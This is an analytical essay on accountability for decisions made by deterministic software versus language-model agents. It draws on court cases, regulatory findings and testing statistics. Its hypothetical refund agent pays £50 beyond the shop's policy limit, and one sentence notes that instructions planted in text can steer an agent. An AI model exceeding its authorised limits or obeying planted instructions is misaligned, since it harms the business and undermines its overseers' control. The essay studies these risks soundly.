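# Accountability for the outcomes of context-dependent and probabilistic software

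## What accountability for a program's actions involves

Organisations use software to pay refunds, reject insurance claims and place orders, often without anyone reviewing the individual case. Accountability for such an action means that somebody must explain it to a person or body with the right to ask, and may face consequences for it.

How much a person can answer for depends partly on what determines the program's actions. In fixed-sequence software, people write every possible step in advance, along with the conditions for taking it. A context-dependent system selects its steps as it runs, based on a goal and the information available at that point. Many recent context-dependent systems use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, and some can take actions as well as write text. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces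 competition and consumer law, reported that businesses already use such systems to process refunds, though mostly within narrow limits and often with staff who can take over a case.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

People use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He was writing about the European Union, but AI researchers have since adopted his definition.

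Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose a shop's owner finds an odd refund in the accounts and asks the manager about it. The manager explains what happened and why, and the owner questions the weak parts of the explanation. The owner then accepts the explanation, reprimands the manager or changes the procedure.

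Scholars disagree over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens includes it, because without it an actor merely supplies information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot formally punish anyone may still win redress for a complainant, and some forums give praise.

The definition excludes transparency and control, which people often mistake for accountability. A shop that publishes its refund code is transparent, but publishing the code doesn't make anyone answer to a forum. A cap on refund payments is a form of control, and it works without anyone having to justify anything. Control can come before the event, whereas accountability comes mainly afterwards and includes establishing the facts and assigning causes, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also stresses. Accountability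 still shapes what people do beforehand, because they expect to be questioned.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar test to the program itself as the actor and concludes that today's AI too often fails it, because people cannot question the system, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, are more hopeful about the questioning. In their example, a supply robot arrives late during an earthquake relief operation and a human operator asks it why. The robot's replies show that it gave way to a rescue robot, met an unmapped obstacle, and did not request a new aerial map because its rule for doing so applied only to maps at least a day old. The operator changes the rule for every robot. Later, several mapping drones fail because the operator had also postponed their maintenance to fit in more flights, and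 a supervisor finds that the operator should have consulted a technician first.

Cranefield and Oren count the changed rule as a proper outcome of accountability, because one purpose of accountability is to improve the system. That seems fair, but the story is invented, and even there, a person orders the repair and a person is judged when a repair goes wrong.

### Cause, blame and liability

A person can help cause an event without being accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from Melvin Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet as a result and later marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage, but nobody can require the passenger to account for it. A person can also be accountable for what others did, as when a minister answers to parliament for the work of low-ranking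 officials in the ministry.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what they knew, intended and were able to do. A clerk who pays a refund on a receipt they could not have known was forged has caused a loss and may well have to explain it, but hardly deserves blame.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to undergo punishment. Lawyers treat it as separate from attribution, which determines whose action a system's action counts as and is usually settled first. Accountability is broader than liability, since a manager can lose a promotion over a bad refund without breaking any law. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, also warns against treating the two as the same, and calls liability without accountability "punishment without proof".

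### The people in the chain

Several parties are involved in a program's actions. The developer builds the model or the system around it, the deployer introduces it in an organisation, and the user gives it tasks. The person affected, such as a customer seeking a refund, may have had no say in how the program was built or used. Chaturvedi and colleagues divide these roles further. They distinguish the company that supplies a model from the one that adds prompts, tools and an interface, and they include overseers. They also note that suppliers update models after release and deployers change the documents that a system draws on. One party can therefore alter the system's behaviour after another has approved it.

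In 2020 Wieringa applied Bovens's definition to this situation. As *No One to Blame* (2026) summarises it, several actors, including developers and users, must explain a system's design, use and outcomes to several kinds of forum. The shop's manager may have to give one explanation to the owner and another to a regulator.

Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the right actor in a large organisation the problem of many hands, and he lists four ways in which forums deal with it. They can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of the whole organisation, or each member in proportion to their contribution. He considers individual accountability by far the most morally adequate. It is also the most demanding, because the forum has to find out what each person contributed.

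When software acts, people contribute mainly by deciding what to build, what to approve, what limits to set and whether to intervene. The forum therefore needs to know how much each decision determined the outcome. Authority over outcomes is a person's power to determine which outcomes occur, through decisions made before or during a run of the program.

A person can have less authority in this sense than their job title implies. Cranefield and Oren describe a chart common in business management that names the people who do the work for each activity and one accountable person with "yes or no authority" over it. A manager with that authority over a refund system may approve it without determining what it will do with most of the claims it receives.

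Organisations have long held people responsible for work they delegate and don't fully control. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), Mateescu describes delegation as authorising another to act on one's behalf while the consequences still concern oneself. The person who delegates gains the other's competence but gives up some direct control. Mateescu argues that with AI systems, users may stay formally responsible for outcomes while taking less and less part in producing them. This would make accountability awkward, because users would have just as much to answer for but less power over the outcomes. The argument is conceptual, and Mateescu does not measure how far people's involvement falls.

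### Language models, agents and context

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. Writing x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens, the model supplies

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the probability of the token at position t given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these values along a text gives the probability of the whole text. To write, the software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The picking usually involves chance, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

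An agent is a context-dependent system built around a language model, with tools through which it can act. The model itself only produces text, but other software treats some of that text as requests to act, known as tool calls. For example, the model might produce a line that names a payment tool, an order number and the sum of £80. The payment software receives the line, makes the payment if its own checks allow it, and returns the result as text.

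Context means all the text and data that the model receives before its next step. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, it includes the system's standing instructions, its tools, external data and the message history. Retrieved data is the part of the context that the agent fetches during the run, such as an email or a database record. The agent works in a loop, so the result of each step can become part of the context and affect the next step. Whoever wrote the instructions therefore wrote only some of the text that the next action depends on.

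### Deterministic and non-deterministic systems

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) draws a similar distinction in the guide to its model law on automated contracting, which states may adopt into their own law. The guide defines a deterministic system, also called a "rule-based system", as one that "always generates the same output given the same input" (UNCITRAL, 2025). The output of a non-deterministic system falls within a range of probabilities, but people may be unable to predict it in a particular case. One system may contain both kinds of component.

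UNCITRAL also distinguishes AI systems, which allow for actions that achieve predefined objectives, from other automated systems, which simply perform predefined actions. It avoids calling AI systems "autonomous" because the word might imply that they have a will of their own. Likewise, saying that an agent "chooses" a step should mean only that the model's output determines the next step.

The two distinctions do not always coincide. A program that draws raffle winners is non-deterministic, but somebody wrote each of its steps and knows every kind of result it can give. Conversely, engineers could make a language model always give the same reply to the same text, but nobody would have written down what it does with a complaint it has never received before. The second distinction matters more for a person's authority over outcomes. Repeatability helps an investigator afterwards, but a manager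 who approves a system wants to know what it will do with future claims, which will seldom match earlier ones word for word.

### A refund desk built two ways

A shop's policy allows refunds for faulty goods within 30 days of purchase, up to £100. The manager can automate the refund desk in two ways.

Version A is fixed-sequence software. The customer fills in a form, and the code pays the refund if three conditions all hold:

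- the fault code is on the approved list;
- no more than 30 days have passed since the purchase;
- the amount is no more than £100.

Version B is an agent whose goal is to handle refund claims according to the shop's policy. It reads the customer's complaint, retrieves the order record and the policy pages, and can call a payment tool that accepts any amount up to £200.

The shop owes its customers more than the policy covers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), in a worked example on refund processing, reminds businesses that statutory rights over faulty goods apply alongside their own terms. We therefore assume that claims outside the policy go to a member of staff, and that the desk may pay refunds by itself only within the policy's limits.

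Suppose a customer writes in about a £150 coffee machine that stopped working after 20 days. Version A will not pay this claim or any like it, however the customer words it, and the manager decided this by approving the £100 condition. With Version B, the agent may retrieve the policy, apply the limit and pass the claim to staff. Or it may give more weight to the fault and the date than to the amount, and request £150, which the payment tool will accept. The result depends on the complaint, on which pages the agent retrieved, and to some extent on chance. The manager's approval of Version B settled only that no single payment will exceed £200, because the payment tool checks this with a fixed rule.

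Five more terms help to describe the £150 payment. Permission is what the surrounding software technically lets the agent do, which here is to pay up to £200. An instruction is what someone has told the agent to do or not to do. Here the agent was told to follow the policy, which allows payments of up to £100. Purpose is what the person giving the instruction wanted to achieve, including any limits they left unstated. The manager wanted quick refunds on small items. Authorised behaviour is what a person with the right to decide has allowed, as shown by the permission, instruction and purpose together. Executed behaviour is what the system did, which here was to pay £50 more than the policy allows.

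The manager still has a good reason to want Version B. If a customer writes that a lamp "hums and then the lights go out" but gives no fault code, Version A cannot use the description. Version B can probably match it to a fault and pay a refund that the policy plainly allows. The shop gets this flexibility by not deciding how to handle each claim until it arrives.

The CMA expects an agent's results to be uneven. It gives the example of a refund agent that is "not always" taking a shop's extended returns policy into account, and it advises businesses to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's interactions. A coded rule that left out the policy would do so every time, so a single test case could expose the mistake.

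Suppose the owner finds a £150 refund in the accounts and asks the manager to explain it. Under Version A the payment should have been impossible, so either the code differs from what the manager approved or someone entered a false amount, and the manager knows to check both. Under Version B the manager can show the owner the goal, the policy page and the £200 ceiling, and defend approving each one, but none of them explains why the agent paid this claim.

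## How approving fixed-sequence software settles what it will do

By approving Version A of the refund desk, the manager decides future refund claims. This is true only if the running program applies the same £100 limit as the shop's policy, and several people handle that limit between the policy and the program.

### From the policy to a payment

The policy is too vague for a computer to apply. "Within 30 days of purchase" leaves open whether the day of purchase counts, and whether the period starts when the customer orders a lamp or when it arrives. Someone has to settle these points and write the answers into a specification. One programmer turns the specification into code, another reviews the code against it, and a tester runs the program on invented claims.

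Version A is easy to test because each of its three conditions either holds or doesn't, which makes only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. One leads to a payment and the other seven send the claim to a member of staff. A tester can try all eight, then claims on either side of each limit, such as 30 and 31 days or £100 and £100.01. A program with 30 independent conditions has over a billion combinations, so its testers can try only a selection, but a reviewer can still read the lines that decide any particular case.

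When the tests pass, the manager approves a release, the exact version that will go into use. Many organisations sign their releases digitally. Software calculates a fingerprint of the program file, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character, and the person responsible signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Each server can then check that the file is the one that person signed before running it. A valid signature is good evidence of who approved which version, but not that the program is correct.

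When a claim arrives, the server runs the release:

y = f(x, s)

Here f is the release, x is what the customer enters on the form, and s is the stored state, which includes the order records, today's date and the list of approved fault codes. The result y is either a payment or a referral to staff. A customer can change the result by changing x, but only by switching the software to another branch that somebody wrote.

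The manager's approval therefore applies to later claims. If the owner queries a payment, an investigator can put the same x and s into the same f, get the same payment, and follow the program to the lines that allowed it. The shop's development records should show who wrote those lines and who approved them. The investigator needs the state as well as the form, because a claim that the desk paid in June will fail the 30-day condition in December unless the investigator sets the date back. Anyone who can edit the list of fault codes can change what the desk pays without touching the program, so the manager needs to control changes to the list too.

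Tracing is less straightforward when the cause is something missing from the program. The three conditions don't include a check on whether the shop has already refunded the purchase, so a customer could send the same form twice and receive two payments. No line in the program specifies a double payment, but the reviewer, the tester and the manager could each have found the gap, and the owner can ask them why they missed it. A person who approves fixed-sequence software settles what it will do, including things they never thought of.

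### Proving that everyone got the same rule

The owner can inspect the code, but customers usually can't. A customer whose claim fails may suspect that the shop has an easier rule for its friends. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, discusses the same worry about loan applications, visas and tax audits. It uses the term "procedural regularity" to mean that a decision-maker follows an announced set of rules consistently in every case.

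Publishing the code to demonstrate this can expose private information or help tax cheats avoid an audit, and it doesn't prove that the published code is the code that ran. A summary of the work, also titled *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), instead proposes partial transparency, in which the organisation discloses some things, keeps others secret, and uses cryptography to prove how the two are related.

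Two standard cryptographic tools show how this can work. The first is a commitment. Before taking any claims, the shop publishes a string C calculated from its rule f and a random number. Nobody can work out f from C, and the shop cannot later produce a different rule that fits C. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. For each claim x and decision y, the shop issues a proof that the rule used to calculate C gives y for x. Customers can check these proofs by computer. If all their proofs are valid for the same C, the shop applied one rule to all of them and fixed that rule in advance.

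A shop could pass this test with a bad rule. It could prove that it refused every claim over £100, even though some of those customers might have had a statutory right to a refund. The proof doesn't show that the inputs were true either. If the order record contains the wrong purchase date, the shop can make the wrong decision and still issue a valid proof.

Kroll and colleagues treat procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination and compliance with the law, so they don't claim that it settles either. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) is more doubtful about technical tools. Kim argues that techniques such as randomisation or constraints set in advance cannot guarantee that a system is free of bias, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. The two positions are fairly easy to combine, since a proof of consistency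 gives someone who suspects discrimination a fixed rule to challenge, but they still need evidence about whom the rule disadvantages.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Procedural regularity concerns whether a program followed its rule. A harder problem arises when a program follows its rule but the result surprises everyone, including its programmer. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether such a result was binding.

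Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its Quoter Program, which kept the market supplied with orders based on prices from other exchanges. B2C2, another trading company, used software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. This software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that there might be too few orders and that the program would stop, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

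On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but, by an oversight, did not update the Quoter Program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the few prices left, that two customers who were trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which came to be B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades the exchange took about 3,092 bitcoin from the two customers' accounts for about 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the going rate. One of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin.

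Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, so Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other side knew or should have known, but the programs had made these trades around midnight, and nobody at either company was aware of them at the time.

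Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges could therefore trace a trade back to the instruction behind it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he wrote the instruction to take advantage of such a mistake.

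The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only at the time he wrote the relevant code. The majority extended the period to when the programs formed the contract, a departure that the law firm WongPartnership notes in *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. Without the extension, a trader could discover another party's mistake after writing a program, leave the program running to profit from it, and escape the rule. Two academics, whom the court quoted, had objected that a programmer could not realistically know of a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, not its details.

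The evidence indicated that Boonen had not planned this. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something strange happened, and he had reduced the fallback price twice before settling on 10 bitcoin. He thought trades at this price were unlikely, and he did not know about Quoine's fault. At 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the contracts existed and the relevant period had ended. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

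Jonathan Mance dissented. He accepted that the customers' mistake did not strictly concern a term, but he considered the court's power to set contracts aside flexible enough to cover it. He mainly objected that the majority's test left out market conditions that night. Quoine could have met that test only by showing that Boonen foresaw these particular trades, which was impossible, or that he knew every conceivable trade at his price would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and Boonen's email showed that such a trader would have thought them a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. The majority found this hypothetical artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review a deal before it became binding.

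The majority convincingly explained what Boonen had decided. He chose the price and the conditions in which his program would use it, though he didn't foresee the night when those conditions arose. It is less clear that these choices should determine who keeps the money. Mance has the stronger argument on fairness, because Boonen recognised the error almost as soon as he saw the trades and, as Mance pointed out, nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

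### Why the reasoning is hard to apply to an agent

Version B, the shop's refund agent, refunded £150 for a coffee machine when the policy allowed £100. Under the majority's method, a court would work backwards from the payment to the person who had programmed that output. But the manager only set the goal and the £200 ceiling, the developer built the model, and the customer described a fault. None of them decided to pay £150 on this claim. The court could reasonably ask why the manager allowed payments up to £200, or whether anyone expected the agent to exceed the policy, but those questions are about the range of payments the agent could make rather than why it made this one.

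Making the agent's output repeatable would not remove the difficulty. The Singapore judges defined a deterministic program as one that gives the same output for the same input, then restated this as a program that cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. B2C2's software met both descriptions, but a language model that always repeats its answers meets only the first. The majority's reasoning depends on the second, because a programmer's intentions explain an output only if the programmer decided what the output would be. A proof of procedural regularity would lose much of its value for the same reason. The shop could prove that it had used the same model and settings for every claim, but customers would have no rule they could understand and check their own claims against.

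The trial judge had expected the law on knowledge to develop through new disputes, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". Part of the majority's approach would apply to an agent with little change. If the manager notices that Version B is overpaying and leaves it running, the manager has relevant knowledge, whatever the programmers intended. Mance's test would be even easier to apply, because the court would look at the result and the circumstances instead of the programmer's state of mind. However, it covers only errors that any reasonable person would recognise at once. A price 250 times the market rate is such an error, but a refund £50 over a shop's limit may not be.

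### When the approved program is not the one running

Both sides in *Quoine* accepted that their trading algorithms had worked as intended. Software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, did not work as intended on 1 August 2012, and the firm lost more than $460 million after its staff failed to replace an old program on one server. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

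Knight used an automated router that filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the market. In late July 2012 the firm began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it reached the customer's total. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router's code and never retested Power Peg.

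One of Knight's technicians failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required this. When the programme began, seven servers processed their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal when it had traded enough shares. It generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

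The eighth server was as deterministic as the other seven. Given the same orders and market responses, it would have done the same again, and an investigator could trace its trades to particular lines of code. The decision to adopt the new code worked as Knight intended on seven servers, but on the eighth it revived a function that the firm had meant to delete and had not intended anyone to use in 2012. A deterministic program therefore behaved in a way that Knight had not authorised.

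A digital signature might not have caught this, because the old version could also have had a valid signature. Knight needed to compare what was on each server with the release it had approved. The shop has the same weakness if it runs Version A on several servers. A server that still has an earlier release with a £200 limit will refund the £150 coffee machine, even though the manager approved a £100 limit.

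Knight also missed chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The router had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that would stop trading. Staff saw the account growing on a screen that did not show the limit.

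Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The charges concerned the firm's controls and reviews, so the SEC did not have to attribute the failure entirely to the technician's mistake.

### When a court trusts the record

The Knight trades were real, but in the Post Office Horizon scandal, faulty software recorded losses that had not happened. Sub-postmasters, who run local Post Office branches in the UK, had to account for their takings through a system called Horizon. When it showed unexplained shortfalls, many of them faced prosecution, and courts relied on its records. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them because of faults in the software, as the technology law organisation SCL recounts in *Use of computer evidence in court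 to be interrogated* (2025).

The law of evidence made the records hard to challenge. Before 2000, courts in England and Wales could admit a computer record only after hearing evidence about how the computer had been working. Harris (2025), writing for the law firm Olliers, explains that courts now presume instead that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. To rebut this presumption, an accused person needs evidence of a fault, which is difficult to find without the system's code and internal logs. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to prevent sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls.

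Determinism may make such a presumption look safer than it is. A program that calculates a balance wrongly will do so again whenever it has the same input and state, so a rerun can reproduce a false shortfall exactly, which might look like confirmation. To expose the error, someone has to read the code or compare the balance with evidence from outside the system, such as cash, receipts or bank statements.

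In January 2025 the presumption was still the rule in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) set it out as the current principle in a call for evidence, now closed, on whether to change it. In PROBabLE Futures' *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), academics who study probabilistic AI in criminal justice called both the presumption and the requirement it replaced outdated.

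In June 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the police investigation into Horizon was continuing and that a former head of the Post Office's legal department faced a disciplinary case for allegedly failing to cooperate with the public inquiry. She had declined to give oral evidence, and the inquiry's chair said that he had no adequate means of compelling her because she was not a British national and lived abroad.

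### What an organisation has to add

Because Version A is deterministic, its manager can find out before the first claim how the desk will treat any form a customer might submit. The same property later helps an investigator trace a payment to the people who made it possible. Neither advantage helps much if the shop doesn't know which release was running or has thrown away the form and the state.

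The market access rule makes some of this work mandatory. Brokers must keep a written description of their risk controls and regularly review how well they work, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC found Knight's 2012 certificate defective because it did not certify that compliance. The requirement gives the chief executive a reason to ask about the running system and makes them answerable if nobody asked.

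A refund desk needs a smaller version of the same arrangement. One employee should check the software release on every server, read the error messages and have the power to switch the desk off. The shop should keep the form, the date and the fault-code list the program used for each decision. If the shop uses the desk's records to accuse a clerk of stealing, it should have to disclose the code and the logs, because the clerk cannot otherwise find out whether the records are wrong.

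## How a context-dependent system chooses its actions, and what testing it establishes

The refund desk manager can read Version A's three conditions and predict what it will do with the £150 coffee machine. Version B, the agent, handles the claim in several steps without such a list, and the model receives different text at each step.

### One refund, step by step

The customer writes that the coffee machine stopped working after 20 days. The software around the model assembles the first context from the manager's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model then produces, token by token, a tool call to retrieve the order record. The order database returns the price and the purchase date, and the software adds them to the context before running the model again.

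The next call searches the shop's policy pages. Suppose the shop keeps the 30-day rule on one page and the £100 limit on another. If the search returns both pages, the model will probably refer the claim to staff. If it returns only the first page, nothing in the context counts against a £150 refund, and the model will probably call the payment tool. The tool pays, because £150 is below its £200 ceiling, and returns a confirmation. The confirmation enters the context, the model writes a message telling the customer the money is on its way, and the run ends.

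Each choice in this run has a probability that depends on the whole context at that point:

P(aₜ | I, Dₜ, Hₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, I is the instructions, Dₜ is the data it has retrieved so far, and Hₜ is the history, which includes the customer's message and the agent's earlier calls. The manager wrote I and probably the policy pages, but the customer wrote part of Hₜ, and the agent's search determined which pages entered Dₜ. An early mistake stays in the context, where it can affect every later step.

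The discussion below uses invented figures. When both policy pages are in the context, the model gives a referral a probability of 98% and a payment 2%. When only the first page is in the context, it gives a referral 30% and a payment 70%.

### Sampling, rounding and context

Random sampling is the most familiar reason an agent treats the same claim differently on different occasions. The software usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so even with both pages in the context, about one in 50 identical claims would end in a wrongful payment. Engineers can reduce this rate by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the 2% chance of a payment falls to about 0.04%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. However,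 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

Even at a temperature of zero, the same request can produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

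A supplier's server saves time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is and can affect the order of the additions, so other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities that the model calculates for the coffee machine. This matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a run may contain thousands of tokens, and a single different token changes the context for all the later ones.

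Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the model's calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. Repeatable calculations are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version.

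Other engineers soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why operators mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown by scheduling requests so that batches keep the same shape. According to *Vosti* (2026), repeatable arithmetic is not enough, because the server's scheduling and its store of earlier calculations must also supply the same inputs each time. *DiFR* (2025) adds that exact repetition requires the same model, software and processor, whereas real services often use several kinds. A shop that rents its model from a supplier will seldom control any of these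 conditions.

Even without sampling and rounding, the system would still be sensitive to context. In the invented figures, a missing policy page raised the probability of a wrongful payment from 2% to 70%, although the claim was the same. Wording can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions for each of their test tasks in five equivalent ways and found that models varied substantially in how well they handled the changes. They considered this counterintuitive because the same models mostly tolerated simulated technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond. People can exploit this sensitivity by planting instructions in the text an agent reads.

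### Why a repeatable agent is still not fixed-sequence software

Suppose the shop sets the temperature to zero and finds a supplier whose arithmetic is repeatable. The same context now always leads to the same action. With both policy pages in the context, Version B always refers the coffee machine to staff, so the 2% of wrongful payments disappear. With only the first page, it always pays, up from 70% of the time. The agent now handles each context either always correctly or always wrongly, but the manager still doesn't know which, because nobody wrote a branch for each context.

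Version A's conditions allow eight combinations, so a tester can try them all. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of only 20 tokens. Almost all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A reviewer can read the code of a large fixed-sequence program to check what testing missed, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, with no line that sets the limit at £100.

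Running one claim 1,000 times through a perfectly repeatable agent amounts to a single test, so the shop has to vary the claims. Testing an ordinary agent requires both repeated runs, which reveal the effects of sampling and rounding, and varied claims, which reveal the effects of context.

An agent that behaves consistently may be repeating a mistake. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions. Overall, models that took the same steps each time were more often right. On the 36 hardest questions the pattern reversed, and the answer was wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently. This is partly because hard questions were defined as those the models mostly got wrong. Even so, the manager should not treat ten matching answers as proof that the answer is correct. Repeatability is more useful after something has gone wrong,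 when an investigator may want to replay the run.

### What the manager approves at release

The manager cannot inspect how the agent will handle each future claim, so the decision to release it has to rest on a sample. A tester runs the agent on some claims and counts the mistakes, and the manager decides whether the estimated failure rate is acceptable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins. It also keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. Both precautions are sensible, because a manager who sees the results first may be tempted to lower the standard, and a good average could hide a poor record on payments.

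The failure rate for a whole refund can be much higher than the rate for a single step. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each step and a refund takes 20 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. A tester who checked the steps separately would find 99.5% of them correct.

A clean test record also leaves doubt about the true error rate. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 claims through Version B and finds no wrongful refunds. If the true rate of wrongful refunds is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound. With any higher rate, a test of this size would have caught at least one wrongful refund more than 95% of the time. If the shop makes 50,000 refunds a year, a 0.3% rate would mean 150 wrongful ones. The test doesn't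 rule that out, though the true number could be much lower or even zero.

If no test fails, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To lower it to five wrongful refunds a year, the tester would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. An agent that refused every claim would also pass these tests, so the shop has to test for wrongful refusals separately.

Customers may care more about consistency. If an agent gives the right answer 90% of the time, the chance that eight customers with the same faulty lamp all get the right answer is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that, in five attempts at the same refund request, approves it three times and denies it twice. They warn that treating customers in identical circumstances differently could damage the company's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal liability.

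### Where the arithmetic breaks down

These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but mistakes by the same model often share a cause. This affects each calculation differently.

If mistakes in the 20-step refund are independent, 9.5% of refunds will contain at least one, which is close to the worst case. With the same average error rate of 0.5% per step, the share could be as low as 0.5% if the mistakes always fall in the same few runs, or as high as 10% if no run contains more than one. The 9.5% estimate can therefore overstate the number of bad refunds, though each bad refund may contain several mistakes. It also includes refunds in which the agent corrects its mistakes before it pays.

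Correlation between tests weakens the evidence from the 1,000 clean tests. Suppose the tester wrote 50 claims and produced 20 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the agent treats all versions of a claim alike, the shop has in effect run only 50 tests. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.3% to nearly 6%, or almost 3,000 wrongful refunds a year. In use, mistakes with a common cause also tend to occur together. If someone deletes the page with the £100 limit, the agent may overpay every expensive claim until staff notice.

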